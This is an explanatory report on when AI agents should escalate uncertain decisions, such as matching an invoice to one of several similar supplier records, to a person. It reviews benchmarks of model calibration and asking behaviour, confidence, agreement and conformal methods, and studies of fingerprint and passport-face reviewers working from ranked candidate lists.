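In the next test, the prompt stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 1 − 1/4, or 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted a decision as correct if the model escalated in a condition where accuracy was below 75% or acted in one where it was above. They tested this prompt with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

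| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost statement | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor the cost statement helped Qwen much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. With both, it could use the cost ratio in its reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved with the cost statement alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting includes some reasoning. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their percentages are less precise. Even in the best result, the model acted when it should have escalated, or escalated when it should have acted, in about one decision in eight.

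The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked answers. Each answer subtracted the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio and checked whether the result was more than 1. With the original wording of the costs, the model then made the right decision every time, even on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of its training.

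Without the hint, the model was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the invented figure can change the decision, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the formula but not its own accuracy. Ordinary software can already do the multiplication. A payments product lacks a reliable match probability, and this training doesn't supply one. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves something similar for a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The calibration of the weaker model's confidence limits how much it loses through badly timed handovers.

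These tests involve a simpler task than choosing a record. Each case had two possible answers, while the Northgate invoice has three candidates and may match none of them. Most conditions included a hint that stated the accuracy, and no model had to carry out the action it chose. Developers have also released much stronger models since.

### Newer models with tools

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models from five families, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models read 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. If two files had the same name, for example, asking which one the user meant would count as asking for a missing fact.

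Many scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in one feature. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, yet it acted just as often at high stakes as at low stakes in all 12 pairs, so high agreement with people evidently doesn't show that a model adjusts to the stakes. The size of these effects is uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

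Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of its tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But a company that tests its agent by asking whether it should check with someone first may overestimate how often the agent will do so.

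The models did far better when a written policy settled whether to ask. Three of them were right 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. So a rule such as "ask before paying more than $800 to a supplier matched by name alone" seems much safer than telling an agent to use good judgment.

An agent may also fail to notice that it needs to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. Claude's questions resolved 61% of the gaps in these tasks, and GPT-5.4's resolved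 23%.

When the researchers took away Claude's access to the databases, it found only 11% of the gaps. An agent without access to the supplier file would also miss the problem with the Northgate invoice, because the instruction "pay this invoice" doesn't show that the file holds three similar names. An agent has to search before it can know that it should ask. Trinh and colleagues also found that a smaller model asked better questions and solved more tasks after they trained it with rewards for asking relevant ones.

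### Stated confidence

The simplest trigger for escalation is the confidence score a model gives when asked. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, tested this on a task very close to record choice. They used 2,000 payment descriptions from Mastercard data, each with 19 to 21 candidate merchant records; 696 of the descriptions had no correct candidate. A model had to pick a record or answer that there was no match, and state its confidence in the merchant's name.

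The same stated confidence corresponded to different error rates in different models. Among choices with a confidence of at least 0.86, Muse Glimmer 30B was wrong on 8 of 1,077, or 0.7%, and Gemma 4 31B was wrong on 33 of 1,175, or 2.8%. If those rates held for supplier payments, the agent could pay up to about $3,200 without asking when using Muse, but only about $850 when using Gemma. Huang and colleagues therefore use stated confidence to rank choices and don't treat it as a probability.

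*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a request for confidence without changing its meaning moved the reported confidence for 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Models' stated confidence is less reliable on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each one worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73% when the actual success rate was 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when it was 22%.

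A company can correct an agent's stated confidence by fitting a curve that converts it into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the average gap between stated and actual rates from 42 points to 1. But a working solution had originally scored higher than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correction doesn't change how solutions rank, so most tasks would end up with a probability of success near 35%. Those probabilities would be accurate on average but would give little help in deciding which solutions a person should check.

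A task may also require an agent to choose several records. When it chooses three, each with a match probability of 0.97, the chance that all three are right is 91% if its mistakes are independent and up to 97% if they tend to occur on the same tasks. Good calibration at each step therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their experiments, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

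### Agreement across repeated runs

Another option is to run the agent several times and count how often it picks the same record. If it picks Northgate Supply Inc. in nine runs out of ten, the product treats that as 90% confidence. This can reveal a guess that changes from run to run, but not a mistake the agent makes every time, such as always preferring the shorter company name.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer to hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that, on easier trivia questions, agreement among three extra answers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' stated confidence did. DeepSeek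 repeated its error in all three extra answers for four of its nine mistakes, and Claude Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

Repeated runs can also agree because of an option's position in a list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when the options in 48 multiple-choice questions changed order, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions the true drop could be much smaller. Its most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. An agent that sees the same candidate list ten times might likewise pick the top record every time because of its position. Shuffling the list between runs would reveal this.

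Using two different models may catch errors that one model repeats. When Huang and colleagues accepted a merchant only if Muse and Gemma both chose it with a confidence of at least 0.86, 5 of 938 choices were wrong. Each model alone had a higher error rate but accepted more cases.

The pair did worse when both models answered that there was no match. At a slightly lower confidence threshold of 0.80, they agreed on this in 695 cases and were wrong in 46. In 43 of the 46, both models had left the record blank from the start, so no confidence threshold could have recovered the match. A reviewer who saw only the cases where the models disagreed would not see these missed links. Huang and colleagues recommend also checking a sample of the answers on which the models agree.

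### The gap between the top two candidates

A small gap between the probabilities of the first and second candidates suggests that the agent can't tell them apart. If the top Northgate record has a probability of 0.52 and the next has 0.47, a person should probably check, however thorough the search was.

The gap between the top two candidates' probabilities can mislead when the right record might be missing. Suppose one invoice has candidates at 0.60 and 0.05, with a 0.35 chance that neither is right, and another has candidates at 0.75 and 0.25. The first invoice has the larger gap, 0.55 compared with 0.50, but its top candidate is wrong 40% of the time, compared with only 25% for the second invoice. Treating "none of these" as a candidate largely fixes this, because the first invoice's gap shrinks to 0.25.

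Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, compared several triggers for sending content-moderation decisions to a person. Three were based on the probabilities that a model assigns internally to its possible answers: the top probability, the gap between the top two, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. These three performed almost identically. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of about 900 text decisions, the gap led to 331 reviews and a total cost of $132, and the other two cost $138 each, compared with $127 for never asking a person.

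### A separately calibrated matcher

Bachar and colleagues did much better by training a small statistical model to predict when the language model would be wrong. Its inputs were the same probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had marked its answer inconclusive. For GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the cost to $38 and the number of reviews to 148. The gains were smaller on a set of videos in 12 languages, and for some models they disappeared.

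In that study a mistake cost only about 1.6 times as much as a review, so avoiding needless reviews saved a lot of money. A payments company would care more about catching errors. It would also need to check the probabilities against its own error rate, because the researchers had removed many correct answers from their data to give the statistical model enough wrong ones.

Temperature scaling is a simpler calibrator that adjusts one score. It divides the matcher's raw score by a constant, chosen to work best on past cases, before converting it to a probability. A constant above 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, but no single constant can correct a score that is too high in one range and too low in another. Kamsteeg and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's average calibration gap by up to 24%, although on the product records whose worst band of scores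 had been off by 93 points, that band was still off by 85.

Calibrating pairs of records isn't enough when the agent searches a list. *CVPL* (2026), a framework for measuring how easily someone could link anonymised records to people, gives the reason. If each wrong candidate has a probability α of passing the threshold, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of m wrong candidates passes is

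1 − (1 − α)^m.

If each wrong candidate independently has a 1% chance of passing the test (α = 1%), the chance that at least one of 20 wrong candidates passes is about 18%. The company should therefore calibrate the final choice from the whole list, including cases where the right record was missing.

Testing whether an agent escalates at the right point requires past choices with known outcomes, and a random sample may contain very few doubtful ones. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) proposes dividing record pairs into bands by score and having people check some from each band. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, estimate the share of wrong links by adding artificial records. Any link between a real record and an artificial one must be wrong, so nobody needs to check it. The estimate depends on how closely the artificial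 records resemble the real ones that cause confusion. For example, adding a made-up supplier called "Quince Plumbing" would reveal little about how often an agent confuses the three Northgates.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a matcher's scores into a set of plausible records and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes the usual version, which the company could apply to supplier payments as follows:

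1. Collect n past invoices for which it knows the right supplier and which it didn't use to train the matcher.
2. Give each invoice a misfit score, such as 1 minus the match probability of the right supplier.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α, sort the misfit scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new invoice, keep every candidate whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff.

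With 1,000 past invoices and a miss rate of 1%, the cutoff is the 991st smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every candidate with a match probability of at least 0.04. If the three Northgates have probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, only the first is in the set. If their probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the first two are in the set.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the system acts if the conformal set contains exactly one answer and asks a person if it contains several or none. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) applies conformal sets to a model's choice of database tables and columns, with a person as the fallback.

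The guarantee holds even if the match probabilities aren't calibrated, though poor scores produce larger sets and more questions. But the new invoice and the past ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That assumption fails if the company buys a business with unfamiliar suppliers, or if a fraudster starts imitating existing suppliers. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) adds that the guarantee may also fail when people disagree about the right answer.

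The 99% guarantee is also an average over all invoices, including those that go to a person, so it does not mean that 99% of automatic payments will be correct. Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices with a 1% miss rate, so about 10 sets leave out the right supplier. If the agent acts alone on 400 invoices and all 10 misses are among them, it is wrong on 2.5% of those 400.

A conformal set also can't include a record that the search never found. If the right supplier is missing from the candidate list on 3% of invoices, no set drawn from that list can contain it 99% of the time. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes a related problem for language models, whose candidate answers come from a limited number of samples.

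For payments, the main drawback is that a single miss rate doesn't account for the cost of an error, much as Fellegi and Sunter's fixed error limits don't. The company could set a stricter miss rate for large payments, but it would need more past cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that with too few cases, the prediction set includes every possible answer. On a $20,000 invoice, the cost boundary is a 0.12% chance of error. With a miss rate that low, the set can't exclude any supplier until the company has at least 833 past invoices to calibrate on.

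## Fingerprint examiners given reordered candidate lists

When an agent asks a person to review its choice of record, the reviewer will often see the agent's candidate list with the most likely record at the top. Fingerprint examiners have worked with such lists for decades. They enter a mark from a crime scene into an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar prints, each with a score. The examiner then decides which print, if any, came from the same finger as the mark.

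Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a print's place in the candidate list affects examiners' decisions. The study is probably the closest direct test of how people handle a ranked list in their real work. The 23 examiners were all qualified to give expert evidence in court. They did the comparisons in their usual casework software and didn't know they were in a study, which matters because people who know researchers are testing them for bias may act differently.

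In Experiment 1, Dror and Wertheim used 160 marks of medium or low quality, since bias has more effect when a print is hard to read. They searched for each mark in a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints, taking 10 candidates for half the marks and 20 for the other half. They then made five versions of each list. One left out the matching print, and the other four had it in different places:

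- first
- near the top (2nd of 10 or 3rd of 20)
- low down (8th of 10 or 15th of 20)
- last

Different examiners received different versions for the same mark, so the researchers could see how the same pair of prints fared in different places.

The examiners had to call every candidate an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after they had found a match. Position probably mattered less than it would in the laboratories that let examiners stop at the first identification, because nobody could leave the bottom of the list unread. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. About half of the 3,680 lists contained the matching print, whereas most searches in real casework don't turn up a match.

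### Missed matches

Examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4%. They wrongly excluded 273 and called 229 inconclusive. Dror and Wertheim give the results for each place as percentages, which imply these counts:

| Place of the matching print | True matches | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
| Low down | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
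| Last | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance (p = .336). Examiners missed 26.2% of matches listed first and 28.6% of matches listed elsewhere. A rough 95% confidence interval for that 2.4-point gap runs from about −2 to 6.5 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Examiners spent longest on the matching print when it came first in the list. They spent less time on it even when it came last, although the time recorded there included the extra clicks needed to submit the finished list. Shorter comparisons were more likely to end in a miss.

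Dror and Wertheim then fitted a model that let the effect of position vary with comparison time, and it did vary (p = .007). If the times are in seconds, as their size suggests, the model's coefficients imply that examiners who spent 20 seconds on a matching print missed it about 42% of the time when it was first in the list and 55% of the time when it was lower. The gap closes at a little over two minutes and then reverses. At 400 seconds, the predicted miss rates are 22% in first place and 17% lower down. The reversal may only reflect the simple curves that the model fits, but it helps to explain why position made so little difference overall.

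The examiners chose how long to spend on each comparison, so the link between speed and misses doesn't show that hurrying caused the misses. An examiner might quickly dismiss a true match because the mark is smudged and looks nothing like the print. The poor likeness would then explain both the short comparison and the miss, and making the examiner spend another minute might not help.

Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. In the abstract of the study's journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) state that the match's position affected false exclusions and false inconclusives, but don't mention comparison time. A law review article, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases* (2012), cites the study to support giving examiners more time, on the grounds that quick comparisons made them more prone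 to false identifications, but the interaction in Experiment 1 concerned missed matches.

### False identifications

An examiner who matches a mark to somebody else's print makes a false identification, the fingerprint version of a wrong link. Examiners made 49 false identifications in Experiment 1, or 0.09% of all comparisons, and most involved prints in the first two places on the list. With each step down the list, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35% in lists of 10 and 42% in lists of 20.

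Some of the 49 may have been accidental clicks. In 37 cases the examiner had marked more than one candidate in the same list as a match, which can't be right. Examiners told the researchers that double-clicking was a likely cause. The other 12 still clustered near the top, but the pattern was statistically significant only in the lists of 10 (p = .007, compared with .09 in the lists of 20). Dror and Wertheim were reluctant to discard the 37 altogether, because an examiner who expects the match to be near the top may also click more carelessly there.

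Position may not fully explain this cluster. Dror and Wertheim moved the matching print around, but the other candidates appear to have stayed in the machine's order. If so, the wrong prints near the top were also the ones that looked most like the mark. Examiners might have chosen them for their place in the list, their likeness to the mark, or both.

Dror and Wertheim reply that if likeness alone were responsible, false identifications would occur only in lists without the true match, but some occurred in lists that contained it. This reply assumes that examiners recognise the true match when it is in the list, and these examiners missed it more than a quarter of the time. They also judged each candidate separately, so they did not have to choose the best one. An examiner could reject the right print and accept a lookalike that was near the top because the machine had put it there.

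There were also very few false identifications in the lists that contained the true match. The lists of 20 had four, all placed above the true match. All four may have been slips of the mouse, because the examiner had marked at least one other candidate in the same list as a match, and that candidate may have been the right one. With the possible slips removed, the lists with a true match had only a few false identifications left, all in the lists of 10, and their clustering near the top was not statistically significant (p = .10).

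### Changing the scores and the order

A better test would also shuffle the wrong candidates, so that a print's position in the list did not depend on how similar it was to the mark. The two later experiments partly did this, using new prints.

The methods section describes Experiment 2 as a test of scores alone, but the results also compare lists in the machine's order with lists in which the researchers had randomly paired prints with scores. In some lists they also spread the scores further apart to see whether an unusually high score would sway examiners.

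Examiners missed 304 of 1,224 true matches in this experiment (24.8%). Spreading the scores made no significant difference (p = .186), but shuffling the prints raised the odds of a miss by about 47% (p = .004), and again the effect was stronger in quick comparisons. This is better evidence than Experiment 1's that the machine's ordering influences misses. However, shuffling usually moved the true match down the list and also gave it a lower score, so the result doesn't show whether position, score or both mattered. The score beside the true match averaged 2,936 in the original lists and 1,539 in the shuffled ones. Examiners were also less likely to miss matches with high scores (p = .008).

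The 31 false identifications in Experiment 2 also clustered near the top. In lists of 10, the odds of a false identification fell by about 70% with each step down, and in lists of 20 they fell even faster. This analysis pooled the original and shuffled lists. There were too few errors for Dror and Wertheim to test whether the cluster appeared in the shuffled lists alone, which would settle the question about similarity.

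The lists of 10 give indirect evidence that some of the clustering probably came from the rank that examiners saw, and not from likeness alone. In the model, the odds of a false identification were about 3.4 times as high in the shuffled lists as in the original ones. If about half the lists were shuffled, roughly 12 of the 16 false identifications in lists of 10 came from shuffled lists. If those 12 had been spread evenly across the ten places, the odds could hardly have dropped by 70% per place in the pooled data.

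That evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only 16 errors and a model with five factors. The lists of 20 don't strengthen it, since the estimate there pointed towards fewer false identifications after shuffling and wasn't statistically significant. The print in first place also still had the highest score next to it, so the effect could come from the place, the score or both.

Experiment 3 varied the position of the match, the order of the prints and the spread of the scores. Examiners missed 285 of 1,832 true matches (15.6%), and none of the three changes had a significant overall effect on misses (p = .884 for position). Position didn't significantly affect comparison times either (p = .299), although it had in Experiment 1.

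Dror and Wertheim also fitted a more complicated model to the misses in Experiment 3, dropping factors that didn't improve the fit. In its main effects, misses rose with comparison time and fell when the match was below first place, contrary to their predictions. Other terms in the model partly offset these effects, so neither can be interpreted alone. Selecting a model this way also makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. Examiners made only 22 false identifications in this experiment, too few to say much about where they occurred.

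Dror and Wertheim conclude that ranking influences examiners more than scores do. The evidence for this is mixed. Spreading the scores had no overall effect on misses in either experiment that tried it, which fits their conclusion. In Experiment 3, however, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores, while the match's position in the list had no clear effect on their time. In Experiment 2, score and position changed together. An examiner may well treat a high rank and a high score as the same recommendation.

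### Bigger databases and other examiners

A database of 3,000 people contains few close lookalike prints, but some police systems search tens of millions of prints. As an example of the danger of large databases, Dror and Wertheim cite the Madrid train bombing investigation, in which the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield in 2004 after a search found that his print was remarkably similar to one from the case. Dror and Wertheim's experiments can't show how often examiners would make such mistakes with lists from a database that large.

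*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), a more recent study, gives some reassurance about false identifications. It covers 14,224 decisions by 156 examiners on pairs of prints found by searching the FBI's Next Generation Identification system. Examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people. One person made most of these errors, and no two examiners made the same one. The researchers found no sign that the larger database had increased the rate compared with an earlier study. They gave examiners separate pairs rather than ranked lists, so the study did not test whether a candidate's position in a list affects decisions.

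Missed matches were again much more common. Those examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the true matches and called another 17.5% inconclusive. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, the wrong exclusions alone were about 15%. In the 2025 study, different examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions, so a second opinion would catch many but not all.

Blind tests in Houston produced far fewer misses. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley reviewed 376 prints that the city's forensic laboratory had processed in 144 blind test cases over two and a half years. The examiners made no false identifications, and only two false exclusions when the candidate list contained the right print. Dror and Wertheim had deliberately left out high-quality marks, which may account for part of the difference. Their 27.4% shouldn't be taken as the normal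 miss rate for fingerprint work, let alone for a clerk comparing supplier records.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with reordered lists. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) found that random scores changed how similar faces looked to people but not whom they identified. When they discuss the order of fingerprint lists, they still rely on the 2012 paper alone. They say the researchers randomised the search results, but the 2011 report describes Experiment 1 differently.

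### Shuffling the list or hiding the scores

Dror and Wertheim point out that showing examiners the candidates in random order would be easy, but they stop short of recommending it. The ranking contains information, and somebody would first need to find out whether it helps examiners more than it misleads them.

Shuffling adds work only if examiners can stop at the first match. If they must look at every candidate, as in this study, a list of 20 requires 20 comparisons in any order. If they can stop, and the right print is usually ranked first, a ranked list often requires only one comparison, while a shuffled list of 20 requires 10.5 on average.

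The Dutch police are considering removing the score from their fingerprint candidate lists and shuffling the candidates, according to Gibb and Riemen (2023) in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The lists already leave out names and show only the print, a file number and the score. Gibb and Riemen worry that if a system puts 95% of its hits in first place, examiners will pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them, but they think the proposed change needs more research.

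The FBI Laboratory, by contrast, has made more use of the software's ranking. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022), in *Next Generation Identification system*, explain that its examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because the matching software has become more accurate. The most useful signal was the gap between the top two scores. When the gap was 1,200 points or more, the first candidate was the true match in 99.3% of trials. That is a strong reason to start with the first candidate in those searches, but it doesn't show how well an examiner would recognize that the first candidate was wrong in the other 0.7%.

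Some systems give the examiner a verdict as well as a score. The State of Maine's *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024) describes software that puts a green check mark and the word "IDENT" beside any candidate scoring above 3,500, and "NON-IDENT" beside the rest. The laboratory's procedure calls this threshold "relatively arbitrary". Dror and Wertheim didn't test labels like these, which give a much plainer recommendation than a candidate's position in a list.

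Another proposal is an evidence line-up, in which the examiner receives the suspect's sample among several similar ones without knowing which is which. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment by Larry Miller with 14 forensic science students who compared human hairs. Each student worked on two cases with samples from one suspect and two with samples from five people. They reached significantly fewer wrong conclusions with the line-ups. The article suggests that a colleague could use AFIS to find similar prints for a fingerprint line-up, at little extra cost.

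The Dutch police already hide the ranking from the examiners who check an identification. Once an examiner picks a candidate from the list, two others independently compare the mark with that print. They analyse the mark before they see the print, and they don't see the rest of the list. They do know that somebody thought the print was worth checking, which still suggests a possible match. If the first examiner finds no match, they adjust the mark's recorded features and search again. If that fails, another examiner repeats the process before the system reports that it found no match.

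## Laboratory studies of face lists and search results

Face recognition software also returns ranked candidate lists, and many of the people who check them have little training. In that respect, a payments clerk is more like them than like a court-qualified fingerprint examiner. Passport offices use the software to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software searches the photos on file for the faces most like the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the same person.

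### Finding one face among eight

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check lists of faces chosen by software, using real Australian passport photos. Commercial software chose the eight faces most like each applicant's from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photo of the applicant, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't in the list.

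The 36 students in the first experiment gave the right answer for 45.1% of adults, 41.1% of adolescents and young adults, and 39.0% of children. Half the lists contained no match, so someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The students scored lower because they picked a face from lists without a match more often than they found the right face in lists with one.

A second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff, reviewers and examiners. Reviewers check candidate lists as one of many steps in processing an application. Examiners are specialists who study suspicious cases in detail.

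| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and staff who use the software check about 60 lists a day. But they did no better than people who had never seen the software, and those with more years in the job scored no higher than newcomers. One likely reason is that officers rarely find out when they miss a fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list, but the time limit probably wasn't the main problem, since the students in the first experiment didn't have one and did no better.

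The examiners' 20-point advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. Fingerprint examiners also made far more misses than false identifications. If specialists in supplier records behaved the same way, they would stop more wrong payments but still reject some genuine suppliers.

The size of the examiners' advantage is uncertain because there were only seven of them and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 53% to 85%. The study also can't show whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces tend to become examiners. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues suggest testing people's ability before giving them this work.

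White and colleagues put the eight faces in random positions and showed no scores, so participants had no ranking to follow. Their errors therefore measure how hard it is to check a list of lookalikes. The study doesn't show whether the software's ranking in a real passport office would help by drawing attention to the right face or hurt by drawing attention to a wrong one.

Real lists also contain far fewer matches. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 British passport applications is fraudulent. A reviewer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, even if the software put every one on a list. They also cite laboratory work in which people checking photo identification became worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches were rare. They suggest inserting known matches into real lists, a form of seeded error, to learn how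 well reviewers do in practice.

### Lookalikes and longer lists

In an earlier experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, people looking for a face among ten others made errors on only 30% of lists. Those photos were taken minutes apart rather than years apart, which explains some of the difference. But ageing should matter only when the right person is in the list, and White and colleagues' participants also did badly when the person was absent. White and colleagues attribute this to how closely the wrong candidates resembled the person, because software that searches a million faces can find much closer lookalikes than researchers can by hand in a small collection.

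Another of their results is consistent with this. People usually make more mistakes with faces of other ethnicities, but participants in the second experiment were right on 52.3% of lists for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% of lists for Caucasian ones. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes among them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't measure how alike the faces were.

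Better software might have a similar effect to a larger database. If it finds similar faces more reliably, the wrong candidates on a list will be more convincing. It will also list the right face more often, so the combined accuracy of the software and the person could rise or fall, and testing the software alone can't show which. The software in the passport study had returned the right face among its top eight candidates in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million police photos, but White and colleagues estimate that human error would cut such a figure roughly in half.

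The same thing happens with supplier records. A search returns the three Northgates because their names are alike, so the reviewer cannot easily tell them apart by name. But the reviewer can compare tax numbers or bank accounts, while a passport officer with only two photos must rely on the faces.

Longer lists also make the work harder. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the number of candidates. With lists of 100 faces, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers found fewer of the true matches, picked more wrong faces, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists.

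Heyer and colleagues also found that people tended to reach correct answers quickly and often guessed when a search failed. A slow decision on a long list may therefore be a warning sign. In the fingerprint study, however, quick comparisons more often ended in a miss. A company shouldn't assume that a reviewer who took longer was more careful.

A longer list helps only if it adds more correct matches than it causes reviewers to overlook. Suppose a list of 10 suppliers contains the right one 90% of the time, and reviewers find it in 80% of those cases. They then find the right supplier for 72% of invoices. If a list of 100 contains the right supplier 97% of the time, reviewers must find it in about 74% of those cases to break even. The longer list must also not lead them to pick wrong suppliers more often, but Heyer and colleagues' results suggest that it would.

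### Scores and personal details

An agent's candidate list may show a match probability beside each record. Stewart and Kukucka tested how such numbers affect people's judgment of faces. Their 149 online participants compared a photo of a robber with three candidates, who had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers assigned the scores at random, and none of the candidates was the robber.

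| Confidence score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People thought a face looked more like the robber's when it had a higher score, but the score made no clear difference to whom they identified. The last column shows shares of the 110 people who identified someone. Another 37 correctly answered that none of the three was the robber.

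The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third, so the higher similarity ratings could come from the scores, the order or both. The result for identifications is more striking because the first candidate had both the best score and the best position, yet attracted barely more than a third of the choices. But with only 110 choices, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 26% to 43%, which doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

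Personal details had almost the opposite effect. In a second task, the same people saw three different candidates in a fixed order. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate one of three descriptions: he had committed similar crimes, he was in prison when the crime took place, or he had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51.2% chose the man with the similar crimes, 26.2% the man in prison and 22.6% the Coast Guard veteran. The average similarity ratings differed much less, at 3.53, 3.22 and 3.14, and the overall difference in ratings was not quite statistically significant (p = .058).

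Strangely, 22 people identified a man who was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed he was a prisoner but missed the dates. That fits the results of an attention check at the end, where only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes. Inattention probably made the effects of both scores and details look smaller than they otherwise would have.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number does. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all the faces in the first task were White and all in the second were Black. Most participants were White, and people generally find faces of another race harder to identify, which could leave more room for bias in the second task. If stories have more influence, a note such as "paid last month" beside one of the Northgates could sway a reviewer more than its 97% score.

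The participants had no professional experience of comparing faces, but the same is true of some people who use the software at work. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

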